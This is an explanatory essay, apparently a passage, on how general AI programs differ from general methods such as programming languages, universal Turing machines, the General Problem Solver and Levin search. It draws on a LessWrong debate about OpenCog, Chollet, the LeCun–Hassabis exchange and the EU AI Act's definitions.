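# General-Purpose AI Systems and General Methods of Writing Software: The Difference, and the Evidence That Would Show a Working General AI

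## What is claimed when a program is called a general AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things for which people need intelligence. Most AI programs can do only one kind of work, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and researchers call them narrow AI. A general AI would be one program that can handle a broad range of problems, including unrelated ones. It is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though most people who use that term also mean that the program performs at least as well as a human.

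The word "general" also has an older use in computing. Programmers call a language such as Python general-purpose because they can write almost any program in it. Many software frameworks and learning algorithms are general in the same way, because people can use them, with enough further work, to build a solver for nearly any problem. Such a language, framework or algorithm is a general method. A working general AI would have to solve the problems itself, without a person writing the part specific to each one. Because people call both "general", readers can easily mistake a claim about a method for one about a working program.

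### The argument over OpenCog

In the mid-2010s, the post *Will AGI surprise the world?* asked whether policy-makers and scientists would see AGI coming. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. One reader commented that AGI was ten to twenty years away, or two to five if someone funded a serious project straight away. He argued that the pieces already existed and only had to be fitted together. His main example was OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed to build a general AI.

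Another commenter, who had recently been in a doctoral program in machine learning, doubted that OpenCog could overcome a familiar obstacle. Large stores of facts such as Google's Knowledge Graph are useful, but programs struggle with any knowledge that depends on a complex model of the world. OpenCog's defender replied that the project used the same techniques as everyone else but added a shared data language. It stores the inputs, outputs and working records of every narrow AI component in one format, a hypergraph, which is a network where a single link can join any number of points. The components can then read one another's results, and can also read and change the description of the system they belong to. He compared this to LISP, a programming language from the late 1950s in which programs have the same form as the data they work on, so one program can easily inspect or rewrite another.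 For him, AGI was mostly a matter of connections and self-inspection that let an otherwise ordinary program adapt to situations its programmers had not prepared it for.

Other readers accepted much of this description but rejected the conclusion. One pointed out that a program with access to its own code, but without strong techniques for improving it, will mostly break itself. Another wrote that a platform that lets programs examine themselves and generate code is not enough, because LISP had offered this for decades without leading to AGI. Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb, had not led to AGI either. Representing code as data is trivial, but getting a machine to reason about code is hard.

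The defender also argued that machine learning already amounts to computers writing programs, and that they write better programs than people do for sorting things into categories. The critic replied that a pocket calculator works out cosines faster than Newton could, but that doesn't make it a better mathematician. The critic then asked whether the defender's own unpublished system could write FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, from a description in English, compete in a programming contest, or, if it could only do machine learning, at least beat an established method on a standard benchmark. The defender provided no such evidence, and thought it too dangerous to publish a design for a general AI. *Will AGI surprise the world?* also drew the complaint that "trust me" was a poor substitute for published arguments.

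The critic predicted that machines able to program at a human level were at least twenty years away. That forecast now looks poor, since language models were writing FizzBuzz on request well within ten. But the objection to OpenCog does not depend on it. To know whether a program can solve problems, we have to look at problems it has solved. Its data format may make success more likely, but does not show that it has solved any.

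### Programs, models and the software around them

FizzBuzz is a simple task that can illustrate the terms in this argument. The task is to count from 1 to 100, printing "Fizz" in place of each multiple of 3, "Buzz" in place of each multiple of 5, and "FizzBuzz" in place of each multiple of both. A program for it is a list of instructions, such as taking the next number, dividing it by 15, and checking for a remainder. The computer carries out these instructions exactly as written, including any mistakes.

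A programming language is a notation for such instructions that people can read and write. A computer's processor responds only to numeric codes for very simple operations, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another place in the list, so a program called a compiler translates the notation into these codes. The same compiler will translate FizzBuzz, a payroll system and a flight simulator. It will also translate a FizzBuzz that prints the wrong words, because it checks that the program follows the grammar of the language but has no information about what the programmer wanted.

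Machine learning replaces some of the writing. To build a spam filter by hand, a programmer would have to list the signs of spam, and no such list is ever complete. With machine learning, the programmer sets up a formula containing many adjustable numbers and collects thousands of messages that people have already marked as spam or not. For each message, a training algorithm compares the formula's answer with the human label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the formula sorts new messages fairly well, even though nobody wrote down what spam looks like. This is what the defender meant by computers writing programs.

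Training produces a model. In most current systems the model is a neural network, a large formula built from many simple units arranged in layers. The numbers that training sets in this formula are called weights, and they usually stay fixed once people start to use the model. A language model takes a passage of text, calculates which fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this on the longer passage. Developers usually train it further so that its continuations are useful answers to requests.

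A model on its own only turns an input into an output. It cannot open a file, and it keeps no record of yesterday's conversation. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds in the input, stores whatever the model will need later, and connects the model to tools such as a web browser. In a coding agent, the harness runs the code the model has written and passes any error messages back to the model. When people talk about what "an AI" did, they often mean the model and harness together.

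A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. The established method in the critic's request was random forests, a dependable older technique that takes a vote among many simple decision trees. A score on a public benchmark would have let strangers check the defender's claims while keeping his design almost entirely secret, which weakens his excuse for offering nothing. However, developers can adjust a system to tasks they already know, so evaluators put more trust in held-out tasks, which neither the system nor its developers have seen.

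### Four conditions

A working general AI is a running program that solves a broad range of unrelated problems, with no person writing the problem-specific part. Problem-specific work is whatever someone must write, tune, train or explain for one problem and cannot reuse for an unrelated one. The definition comes down to four conditions:

- it runs;
- it is one program;
- it solves the problem itself, from a statement of it;
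- the problems are many and unrelated.

CogPrime, the design behind OpenCog, does not meet the condition that the program runs. *CogPrime Overview* presents it as a conceptual and technical design for a thinking machine, which might plausibly reach human-level general intelligence "once fully implemented, tuned and tested". A two-volume book of more than a thousand pages gives the fuller account. The design may contain good ideas, but the overview acknowledges that nobody can know how far it will go, and anyone who calls it a general AI is making a forecast. OpenCog's roadmap once placed full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021, and those years passed without it. To count as running, a program must also finish on existing hardware in a reasonable time, because many procedures that would eventually solve a problem take too long to be useful.

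A general AI must be one program, a condition that IBM's game-playing systems did not meet. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Watson beat Ken Jennings at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Neither program could play the other's game. IBM succeeded at both because its engineers built a new system for each.

A program can meet this condition even if it contains a thousand specialized modules, provided that the same software is used on every problem and nobody swaps parts in between. The critic in the LessWrong thread suspected that general intelligence might only ever come from combining many such modules, and gave the example of the human brain, a fairly general architecture that has settled into thousands of specialized parts. If IBM had put Deep Blue and Watson behind a single menu, the result would technically have been one program, but it would have covered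 only two games, and a third would have needed another team of engineers. Combining programs this way does not extend what they can do, so the definition must also specify who does the solving.

LISP fails there because the programmer solves the problem before the language and its compiler come into play. To write FizzBuzz in LISP, for example, the programmer has to notice that the program must test for multiples of 15 before multiples of 3, or else 15 will come out as "Fizz". OpenCog's data language is in the same position as long as people choose the narrow components and decide how to connect them. The defender expected that to change once the system began to rewrite itself. If it had, the resulting program might have met every condition, but the credit would then go to that program for what it could demonstrably do, and the data language would have been a means of building it.

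Stating a problem means describing what would count as an answer, while solving it means working out how to get one. FizzBuzz is a rather weak test because its English description already lists nearly every step. A programming contest is a better test because the organizers describe the input and the output they want, and the contestant has to find a method that gets from one to the other within a time limit.

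The problem statement need not be in English. The defender objected that the FizzBuzz test favors minds like ours. He argued that a general AI could be alien and might learn to interpret human language only late in its development. The critic conceded that an early AGI might not understand natural language, and the definition can allow for this too. The problem can be stated in logical notation or as a set of machine-readable game rules, as long as the person who translates it does not solve it in the process.

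The defender pointed out that a general AI might also respond to a problem by writing a narrow AI for it, and that this is much the same as solving the problem itself "if you draw the system boundary large enough". In a separate discussion in *All of V_V's Comments + Replies*, V_V asked how a general AI that generates specialized ones would differ from one that solves the problems by itself, and the reply was that it would not. That seems right, as long as the boundary includes only software. If it also included the programmer, LISP would count as a general AI too, because a programmer with LISP can solve a great many problems.

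The critic's pocket calculator meets every condition so far. It runs, it is one device with one program, and it works out each answer from only the keys that someone presses. It can solve an astronomical number of different problems, but all of them are arithmetic, and the few procedures its designers built in for adding, multiplying and computing cosines cover every one. The number of problems a program can solve is therefore weak evidence of generality. The problems have to be unrelated, in the sense that work done for one is of no use for another. Fixing a bicycle's gears, drafting a lease and proving a theorem in geometry would be better evidence than ten thousand sums. How broad the range must be is a matter of degree, and definitions of AGI differ widely on it.

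### General, and general at a human level

These conditions deliberately do not require consciousness, a design that resembles the human mind, or the capacity for self-modification that mattered so much to OpenCog's defender. A researcher could verify that a program meets them all without taking a side in the philosophical dispute about whether it experiences anything. The critic questioned whether self-modification is useful or necessary for AGI at all, and under the definition it is one engineering option among others.

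The most important omission is human-level performance on every task, which much of the literature builds into the term. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a progression that ends in AGI, in which artificial reasoners "begin to rival humans in arbitrary domains." That phrase combines a claim about breadth ("arbitrary domains") with a claim about level ("rival humans"). MIRI (2013), a post on the organization's blog, explicitly uses "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably. The critic on LessWrong similarly defines AGI as human-level or better performance across a broad variety of cognitive tasks.

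A program's breadth and its level of skill can vary separately. Deep Blue was better at chess than any human alive and could do nothing else. Another program might play chess like a club beginner, write a passable business letter, plan a bus journey with one unnecessary change, and sometimes debug short programs. Few experts in any of these fields would be impressed, but it would be a general AI in a way that Deep Blue was not. It would show that one program can do all these tasks without anyone writing a separate part for each. For many purposes, it does no harm to treat breadth and skill as one property. Someone who worries about machines outcompeting people, for example, has reason to care about both together.

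If the merged definition is the only one available, a demonstration of this kind has no name, and people can disagree about whether it shows AGI even when they have their facts right. One person may conclude that AGI has arrived because the program has done a wide range of things, while another concludes that it has not because the program does worse than a competent adult on some task. It helps to ask separately whether the program is general and how good it is at each task.

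A claim of generality still has to include some level of performance, because otherwise a program that printed a random sentence in reply to every request would count as handling any subject. The word "solves" in the definition therefore needs a standard of success, and the critic's tests set one in different ways. FizzBuzz has a correct output, a programming contest ranks entrants against one another, and a comparison with random forests measures the program against another program. Only the contest compares the program with people. A claim of generality can rest on any of these standards, as long as whoever makes the claim says which, but a claim of human-level generality needs a comparison with people on every kind of task it covers.

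### Being good at a task and becoming good at it

Late in the thread the defender redefined a general AI as a system that can become good at a task if doing so serves its goals and it has suitable inputs and enough processing power to learn. He said it does not need to be good at any particular task. The critic kept the ordinary definition and compared a general AI to an unknown civilization at first contact, whose members might be difficult to communicate with but would still have to be good at the sort of cognitive tasks that humans are good at.

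The defender explained his view with a thought experiment. He would start with a diagram of a complete human-level AI, including all its specialized components, and remove each component that the remaining ones could rebuild, given the task, the data and the computing time. If they could not rebuild a component, he would replace it with the weakest version that would still let the system rebuild the rest. He would continue until nothing more could be removed. The result would be a seed, a small program that can do very little at first but could, in principle, grow into the complete AI. His own unpublished design combined about a dozen general learning techniques with a common internal language. It had no component for human language, which he expected the system to work out for itself, and he thought it would be very slow at first.

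This changes the condition that the program solves the problem itself from a statement of it. On the defender's view, the program may also need study material and a long period of practice before it produces anything. Whether this change matters depends largely on who organizes the practice. If someone gives the program a chess rulebook and an internet connection, and a month later it plays well, the change is harmless, because the program has solved the problem itself, though slowly, just as a person does who learns chess from a book. But if a team of engineers selects the data for each new task, adjusts the training and starts again when the results are poor, the team is doing problem-specific work. It has a general method for building solvers one at a time.

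The defender's view has some intuitive support, because people say that human beings have general intelligence from birth, meaning the capacity to learn, even though a newborn cannot play chess or draft a lease. But they say this knowing that billions of earlier babies have grown up to do unrelated things that nobody built into them. A new seed program has no such record, and its source code will not usually reveal what it would become after a year of learning. The convincing evidence would be a program that has already become good at a number of unrelated tasks without problem-specific help. Such a program would also satisfy the original definition.

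The qualification about goals is harder to accept. If a general AI need only become good at things that serve its goals, its failure to learn something proves very little. A seed program might study a chess rulebook for a year and still make blunders a beginner could exploit, and its designer could say that chess did not serve the program's goals.

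## Why a programming language is general without solving anything

The designer of a seed program intends it to solve problems itself one day. Nobody expects that of a programming language, yet a language such as LISP is general in a sense that mathematicians can prove. The proof dates from 1936, before electronic computers existed, and helps explain why people mistake a very capable notation for a general AI.

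### The universal machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to know whether a definite method could decide, for any mathematical proposition, whether it has a proof. To show that no such method exists, he first had to define exactly what a method is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he began with a child's exercise book ruled into squares and modelled his machine on the teleprinter. A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a head that can read and replace the symbol on one square, a limited number of internal states, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and that rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

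The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a small machine that adds. It represents a number n by n + 1 ones in a row, so 3 + 4 goes on the tape as four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine starts in state 1 with its head on the leftmost one, and it has six rules:

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | right | 2 |
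| 2 | 1 | 1 | right | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | right | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | left | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | right | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | right | stop |

The machine erases the first one, moves right to the zero, and changes it to a one, leaving nine ones in a row. It then moves back to the left end and erases one more. The remaining eight ones stand for 7. None of the rules refers to addition. Whoever wrote the table worked out beforehand that closing the gap and removing two ones always leaves the sum.

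This machine can only add. Multiplication needs a different table, and chess needs a vastly longer one. But a table is itself a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape for another machine to read, and Turing designed a machine to do this. His universal machine has its own table, which never changes. To imitate the adder, it needs the adder's six rules in some code on one part of its tape, the ones and zeros of 3 + 4 on another part, and a note of the adder's current state and head position. It then repeats four steps:

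1. look up the adder's state in the note, and read the symbol where the adder's head would be;
2. search the six rules for the one that fits that state and symbol;
3. write the symbol that the rule gives;
4. update the note with the new position and state.

The first round erases the leftmost one, as the adder would, and after enough rounds the tape holds eight ones. If someone swaps the six rules for those of a multiplying machine, the same universal machine will multiply. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* quotes Turing's 1936 announcement of "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence".

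Today we would call the table of rules a program and the universal machine a computer. A language is Turing-complete if programmers can use it to write a program for anything a universal machine can compute. LISP, Python and nearly every other widely used language are Turing-complete. But the result assumes an endless tape and unlimited time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. There are also problems that no program can solve, including Turing's original question about proofs.

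Even with these limits, it is hard to imagine a wider kind of generality. One fixed machine covers every problem that has a mechanical solution, but only by imitating other machines. If the part of the tape meant for the rules is blank, the universal machine has nothing to look up. If the adding table omits the final erasure, the universal machine will repeat the mistake and leave nine ones, as though 3 + 4 were 8. Turing explained in 1950 that to make a machine mimic a person doing some complex operation, one has to ask the person how it is done and translate the answer into a table of instructions. He added that writing such tables is what people usually mean by programming.

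### From expressing a solution to finding one

The mistaken argument that leads from here to a general AI has two premises and a conclusion:

- For every computable problem, there is a LISP program that solves it.
- A general AI is anything that solves a broad range of unrelated problems.
- Therefore, LISP is a general AI.

Both premises are acceptable. LISP can express a solution to every computable problem, if we ignore memory and time, and the account of general AI is a loose version of the usual one. The argument fails because the thing that does the solving changes along the way. What we know about LISP is that

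*for every problem p, there is a program s such that s solves p,*

and s may be a different program each time. A general AI would require that

*there is a program s such that, for every problem p in a broad range, s solves p.*

For any problem that a program can solve, a suitable program could be written in LISP. It doesn't follow that one program could solve all those problems, and someone still has to write a program before it can solve anything.

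A defender of the argument could reply that one program does run all the others, namely the universal machine, or the LISP system that plays its part on a modern computer. If we call it U, and write s for a program and x for the data, then

*U(s, x) = s(x).*

This holds for every program s, which is why U looks so capable. But to make a timetable with U, someone has to supply both the list of appointments, x, and a program for making timetables, s, which is the solution. A general AI would receive only the appointments and a description of what counts as a good timetable. A program that could find a suitable s without help would be a much stronger candidate for general AI, but the case for it would depend on how well it searched.

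### Counting the work

It is more useful to count the problem-specific work and say who did it. Three unrelated problems can serve as examples. A clinic has to fit sixty appointments around four doctors, three rooms and one ultrasound machine. A tenant needs an English translation of a letter from a German landlord. An amplifier hums but plays nothing, and its owner has measured the voltage at half a dozen points in the circuit. A good programmer could attempt all three problems in LISP, or the clinic, the tenant and the amplifier's owner could each take their problem to a present-day language model.

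| Problem | What the programmer writes in LISP | What the model's user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | A format for appointments, the rules on who and what can be where, and a procedure that places the hardest cases first and backtracks when it gets stuck | The appointments and the rules, in English |
| Letter | A dictionary, grammars for both languages, and rules for choosing among the senses of a word | The letter, and a request for English |
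| Amplifier | A description of how each part behaves when it works and when it is broken, and a procedure that compares predicted voltages with measured ones | The circuit diagram, the symptom and the readings |

Some of the LISP code may be reusable. The backtracking procedure that fills the clinic's timetable could also help to work through combinations of faults, and the compiler is the same throughout. These shared parts are not problem-specific, but the programmer must still do three substantial pieces of work, of which the translator would probably take the longest and work the worst. The finished scheduler is a good narrow program because it can handle next week's appointments without further help, but it cannot help the tenant.

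With a general-purpose AI model, the users only state their problems, and the same model has to find a way to solve each one. For the clinic, it may well write and run a short scheduling program, which counts as the model's work because no person wrote it. But if the amplifier's owner has to tell the model to look at the capacitor next to the power supply, the owner has found part of the fault. Someone has to check separately whether the model's answers are any good, by looking for double bookings, reading the translation and replacing the suspect part.

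People wrote the translated letters and electronics textbooks in the language model's training text, so a sceptic could object that people did the model's work too, only earlier. One way to answer is to ask how much work people would have saved if one of the three problems had been dropped. Without the landlord's letter, the LISP programmer could have skipped an entire program. The language model's developers would have saved almost nothing, because they carried out the same training for all three problems and countless others. But if they had paid electricians to write out thousands of solved amplifier faults, that would have been work on one kind of problem, and the electricians would deserve some of the credit for the diagnosis.

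### The program and the people behind it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), an AI researcher then at Google, gives a reason for keeping track of credit in this way. He argues that researchers display intelligence in creating a chess program, and that the program is the result of that process. Researchers have long complained of an "AI effect": each time a program does something that seemed to need intelligence, such as playing good checkers, critics object that it isn't really thinking. Chollet argues that this complaint confuses the process of creating a program with the program itself.

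Skill at chess and intelligence are hard to separate in human players. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would have served for many other skills. A strong game is therefore a sign of intelligence in a person. A program may have reached the same strength because its programmers understood chess, in which case its victories are mostly evidence of their intelligence.

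Chollet also describes ANALOGY, a LISP program that a researcher named Evans wrote in the 1960s. It could solve a type of geometric puzzle found in intelligence tests. Developers can study such puzzles, solve them in the abstract, and write the solution into the code. Chollet argues that when they do, the developers rather than the program are solving the test problems. Anyone who saw only the score would credit the program with the developers' reasoning.

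A program could earn credit for solving problems that its developers had not already worked through, even though they made it. People get credit for calculus on the same grounds. Evolution produced the human brain but did no work on calculus, and, as Chollet notes, people today cope with situations that no human met while the species was evolving.

In *Learning and search*, a Foresight Institute post that predates today's language models, J. Storrs Hall takes it as given that AI can handle any particular well-specified task if people put enough programming effort into that task. By "well-specified" he means that programmers can lay out all the necessary concepts in advance, along with code to recognize, predict and use them. But they could not supply in advance the new concepts that people keep acquiring throughout their lives. Hall thought that an automatic search could invent a fairly sophisticated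 concept if someone set it up properly, but that the next concept would need another setup. So there could be a long list of successful AI programs and still no general AI, if each program had its own team.

Some AI researchers have blamed this pattern on methods the field took from ordinary software development, in which people pick a task, break it down, devise a solution, write the code and check the result. The designers of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, think through the floors it will meet and build their conclusions into its rules. Adding machine learning need not change much, since the designers may still choose the inputs and outputs and supervise the training for that single purpose. The complaint seems fair for most AI before large language models, but it fits those models less well because their developers do not choose new inputs and outputs for each task a user might bring.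 Ordinary software methods also did not prevent engineers from building these models. The complaint is most useful as a warning about where to look for hidden human work.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the Turing machine

Turing's result came up in a public argument between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both at length.

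LeCun thinks people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialized and only feels general from the inside. He thinks humans are terrible at chess, for example, because we lack the memory to explore large trees of possible moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops this view further. It argues that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess by human standards, but that it is no longer particularly difficult to create a program that plays far better. Evolution fitted us for a limited set of tasks, and we can't see how many tasks lie outside that set.

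They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which they summarize as showing that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. A system that spreads finite energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none left for each. The number of possible tasks is enormous. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, and there are 2^1024 (a number with 309 digits) different rules that give a yes or a no for each combination. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules.

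Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he objected that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues describe as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he described a general system as one whose architecture could learn anything computable "in the Turing Machine sense", given enough time, memory and data. He counted the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

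The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply. An ordinary laptop running LISP is also an approximate Turing machine, and could compute anything computable if it had enough time, memory and the right program. If that made a brain general, it would make the laptop general too. The word "learn" distinguishes Hassabis's claim, because a system that can learn does not depend on someone else to write the program. Turing's proof does not establish how much a given brain or model can learn in a realistic amount of time. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to object that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they consider far from obvious, finite memory, time and attention restrict us to a tiny part of what is possible. Hassabis does not appear to think the question is settled for current AI either. Fortune (2026) reported that a month later, at Davos, he described current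 systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

His remark about chess and aircraft is much stronger evidence, because it concerns problems that people have solved without being given the solutions. The mathematics of possible tasks does little to weaken it, because nobody has any use for nearly all of those 2^1024 rules. They have no pattern, so the only way to state one is to list its 1,024 answers.

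Goldfeder and colleagues would still rather call what humans have "adaptability", and they hold that a definition limited to what people can do should not use the word "general". Ordinary usage is less strict. A general hospital doesn't treat every possible disease, but it treats a wider range than an eye clinic does. Chollet, too, had kept "generality" for the range of human tasks and used "universality" for anything wider, which he didn't consider a reasonable goal. But Goldfeder and colleagues also make a practical point that holds whichever word is used. There are many valuable tasks that humans can't do, and researchers who aim only to copy people may neglect them.

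In 2026, according to The Decoder, LeCun came closer to counting the work when he suggested that real intelligence shows when someone solves new problems without any prior training, and that current language models therefore lack it. This standard is stricter than asking whether anyone did the work for a particular problem. The model that translated the landlord's letter would fail it because it had extensive training in German and English, even though nobody had prepared it for that letter.

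### The line in European law

The European Union had to draw similar distinctions in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The act applies to "AI systems", so lawmakers needed to exclude ordinary software. *Recital 12*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, separates AI systems from simpler traditional software and programming approaches, and excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". AI systems differ in their capacity to infer, which includes working out how to produce outputs from inputs. By this test, a LISP compiler seems to be ordinary software.

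The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count a spam filter that learned from labelled emails as an AI system, but not a database query or a standard spreadsheet. They also exclude a chess program that uses hand-written rules of thumb and minimax, which looks ahead on the assumption that the opponent will choose the best replies. Yet they include early medical expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied and programmers encoded. The clinic's scheduler could arguably go either way, since the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but exclude classical heuristics. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects people to assess each system individually. The Commission's distinction has little to do with generality, since most of the software it counts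 as AI is narrow.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, point 63, defines a general-purpose AI model as one with considerable breadth that can competently handle "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other developers can build into a variety of systems. Because breadth is hard to measure, the European Commission offers a rough numerical guide in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model will normally qualify if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards.

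The model's capabilities take priority over this figure. A smaller model may qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks, and a larger one may not qualify if it is not. In an example from the guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land, a model passes the numerical test but is not general-purpose because transcribing speech is the only task it performs competently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), models that specialize in weather forecasting or gaming are not general-purpose either.

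This is much closer to a working general AI than anything in Recital 12, and like the four conditions, it doesn't require human-level skill. But the act was written to assign legal duties, so it doesn't specify how much work other people add for each use. A company that trains an existing general-purpose model further, for example to diagnose amplifiers, takes on a model provider's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation, as the European Commission explains. Anyone counting problem-specific work would have to include that training, however little computation it took.

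## General problem solvers and learning algorithms: one method or one program

Before machine learning dominated AI, researchers tried to write a general program by hand. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon proposed one called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. It ran on computers of the time, and the same code could work on logic proofs, puzzles and calculus problems, so it is a much more serious candidate for general AI than a programming language is. Whether it was really general depends on what people had to do before it could start on each kind of problem.

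### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS) used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked the most important difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action was not yet possible, GPS set a subgoal of creating the conditions for it.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs (small, medium and large) sit in a stack on the left of three pegs, with the large one at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack to the right peg by moving one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Means-ends analysis goes roughly like this:

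1. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the left peg and should be on the right, so GPS tries to move it there.
2. The other two discs are in the way. Both would have to be on the middle peg, so GPS makes that a subgoal and starts with the medium disc.
3. The small disc is sitting on the medium one. It has to leave the left peg and stay off the middle one, so GPS moves it to the right, and then moves the medium disc to the middle.
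4. GPS goes back to the large disc. The small disc now blocks the right peg, so GPS moves it to the middle, on top of the medium disc, and then moves the large disc to the right.
5. GPS compares the result with the goal again. The medium disc is now the largest one out of place, so GPS moves the small disc to the left, the medium disc to the right, and the small disc on top of it.

The solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible. The procedure does not depend on discs. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy credits GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the subject matter of the problem.

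The subject matter still had to come from somewhere. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists five things that GPS needs before it can begin. For the Tower of Hanoi they would be:

- a description of the solution (all three discs on the right peg);
- terms for describing any state (which disc is on which peg);
- the possible actions and their conditions (the legal moves);
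- the differences that matter, with tests for detecting them (a disc is on the wrong peg);
- a table that connects each difference with the actions that could reduce it (to correct the large disc's position, move the large disc).

The description, the terms and the legal moves state the puzzle, while the differences and the table are advice on solving it. GPS also needed a rule for which difference to tackle first, and "deal with the largest disc first" is most of what a person has to discover to solve the Tower of Hanoi.

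Even the choice of terms can make a problem easier to solve. In another puzzle that GPS worked on, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. There are 128 possible arrangements of people and boat if the person encoding the puzzle names each traveller, but only 32 if that person just counts how many of each kind are on each bank, which makes the search shorter. In a 1972 draft, *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, McCarthy wanted a formulation that could accept the puzzle as stated, without this kind of help.

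Simon answered the objection that the real problem-solving happens while people prepare the problem. If that were true, he argued, a person who solved several puzzles of one kind in a row would find only the first one a problem, because the preparation would already be done for the rest. This is a fair defence of GPS against the charge that it did nothing. Once someone had encoded symbolic logic, GPS could look for proofs of theorems that nobody had worked through for it. But this only makes GPS a solver for symbolic logic and later, after a person had done new work, a solver for river crossings. Simon himself saw merit in the claim that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them.

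By the end of the 1960s, George Ernst and Allen Newell had the General Problem Solver (GPS) working on eleven kinds of task. The same program handled all of them, with only a new encoding for each, whereas IBM needed a new program to go from chess to *Jeopardy!* But GPS still depended on people for part of each solution.

### McCarthy's diagnosis

McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on generality but could not put his thoughts into publishable form. When he tried again in 1986, he judged the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". He gave two reasons why the General Problem Solver (GPS) had failed as a general solver: most problems do not consist of turning one expression into another by fixed rules, and most of the knowledge people use to solve problems does not fit into such rules.

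McCarthy's example of the second difficulty was MYCIN, a medical program with many rules for inferring which bacterium was making a patient ill. It could not represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. A rule that leads from a laboratory result to a diagnosis is useful only for diagnosis, but a plain fact can serve purposes that nobody had in mind when writing it down. Someone who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use this to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to conclude from a silence that two cars did not crash. McCarthy therefore wanted a database of common-sense facts, expressed in logic, that any program could consult, so that people would do this work once instead of repeating it for each problem.

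McCarthy could not find a way to write the facts in the database. A statement that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds, and birds with their feet in concrete. He and others developed forms of logic in which a bird can fly unless something is abnormal about the case, but he still found the database "elusive". He writes that in the years after 1958 he spent most of his time on "preliminary projects, mainly LISP", so he evidently did not consider the language he had invented to be the intelligent program he wanted to write.

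McCarthy also recalls an early attempt to avoid all this encoding. Friedberg represented behavior as a computer program, made random changes to the program, and tested the results. This representation was very general, since any behavior a computer can produce can be written as a program. But the system only learned to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. A small change in what a program does seldom corresponds to a small change in its text, so random edits were unlikely to lead to anything useful.

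### Trying every program

A systematic search through programs has a much better guarantee than random editing. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a theorem about problems whose answers are easy to check. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) explains that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, apart from a constant factor and a modest added term. Levin's paper did not indicate how to build one. He later recalled adapting an idea from information theory, where Andrey Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff had used Turing's universal machine.

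Finding the factors of a large number is a suitable problem, because anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes Levin's method as running all programs side by side and checking whatever they print. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a share of 2^(−l(p)) of the computer's time. A ten-bit program would get 1/1,024 of the time, and an eleven-bit program half as much. Most programs print nonsense or nothing, and the check rejects them. If p can solve the problem, it will have had enough time to finish once the whole search has run for 2^(l(p)) times as long as p needs by itself. So

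*total time ≤ 2^(l(p)) × (running time of p + time to check its answer).*

Nobody needs to know p in advance, and the search may stop sooner if another program gets there first.

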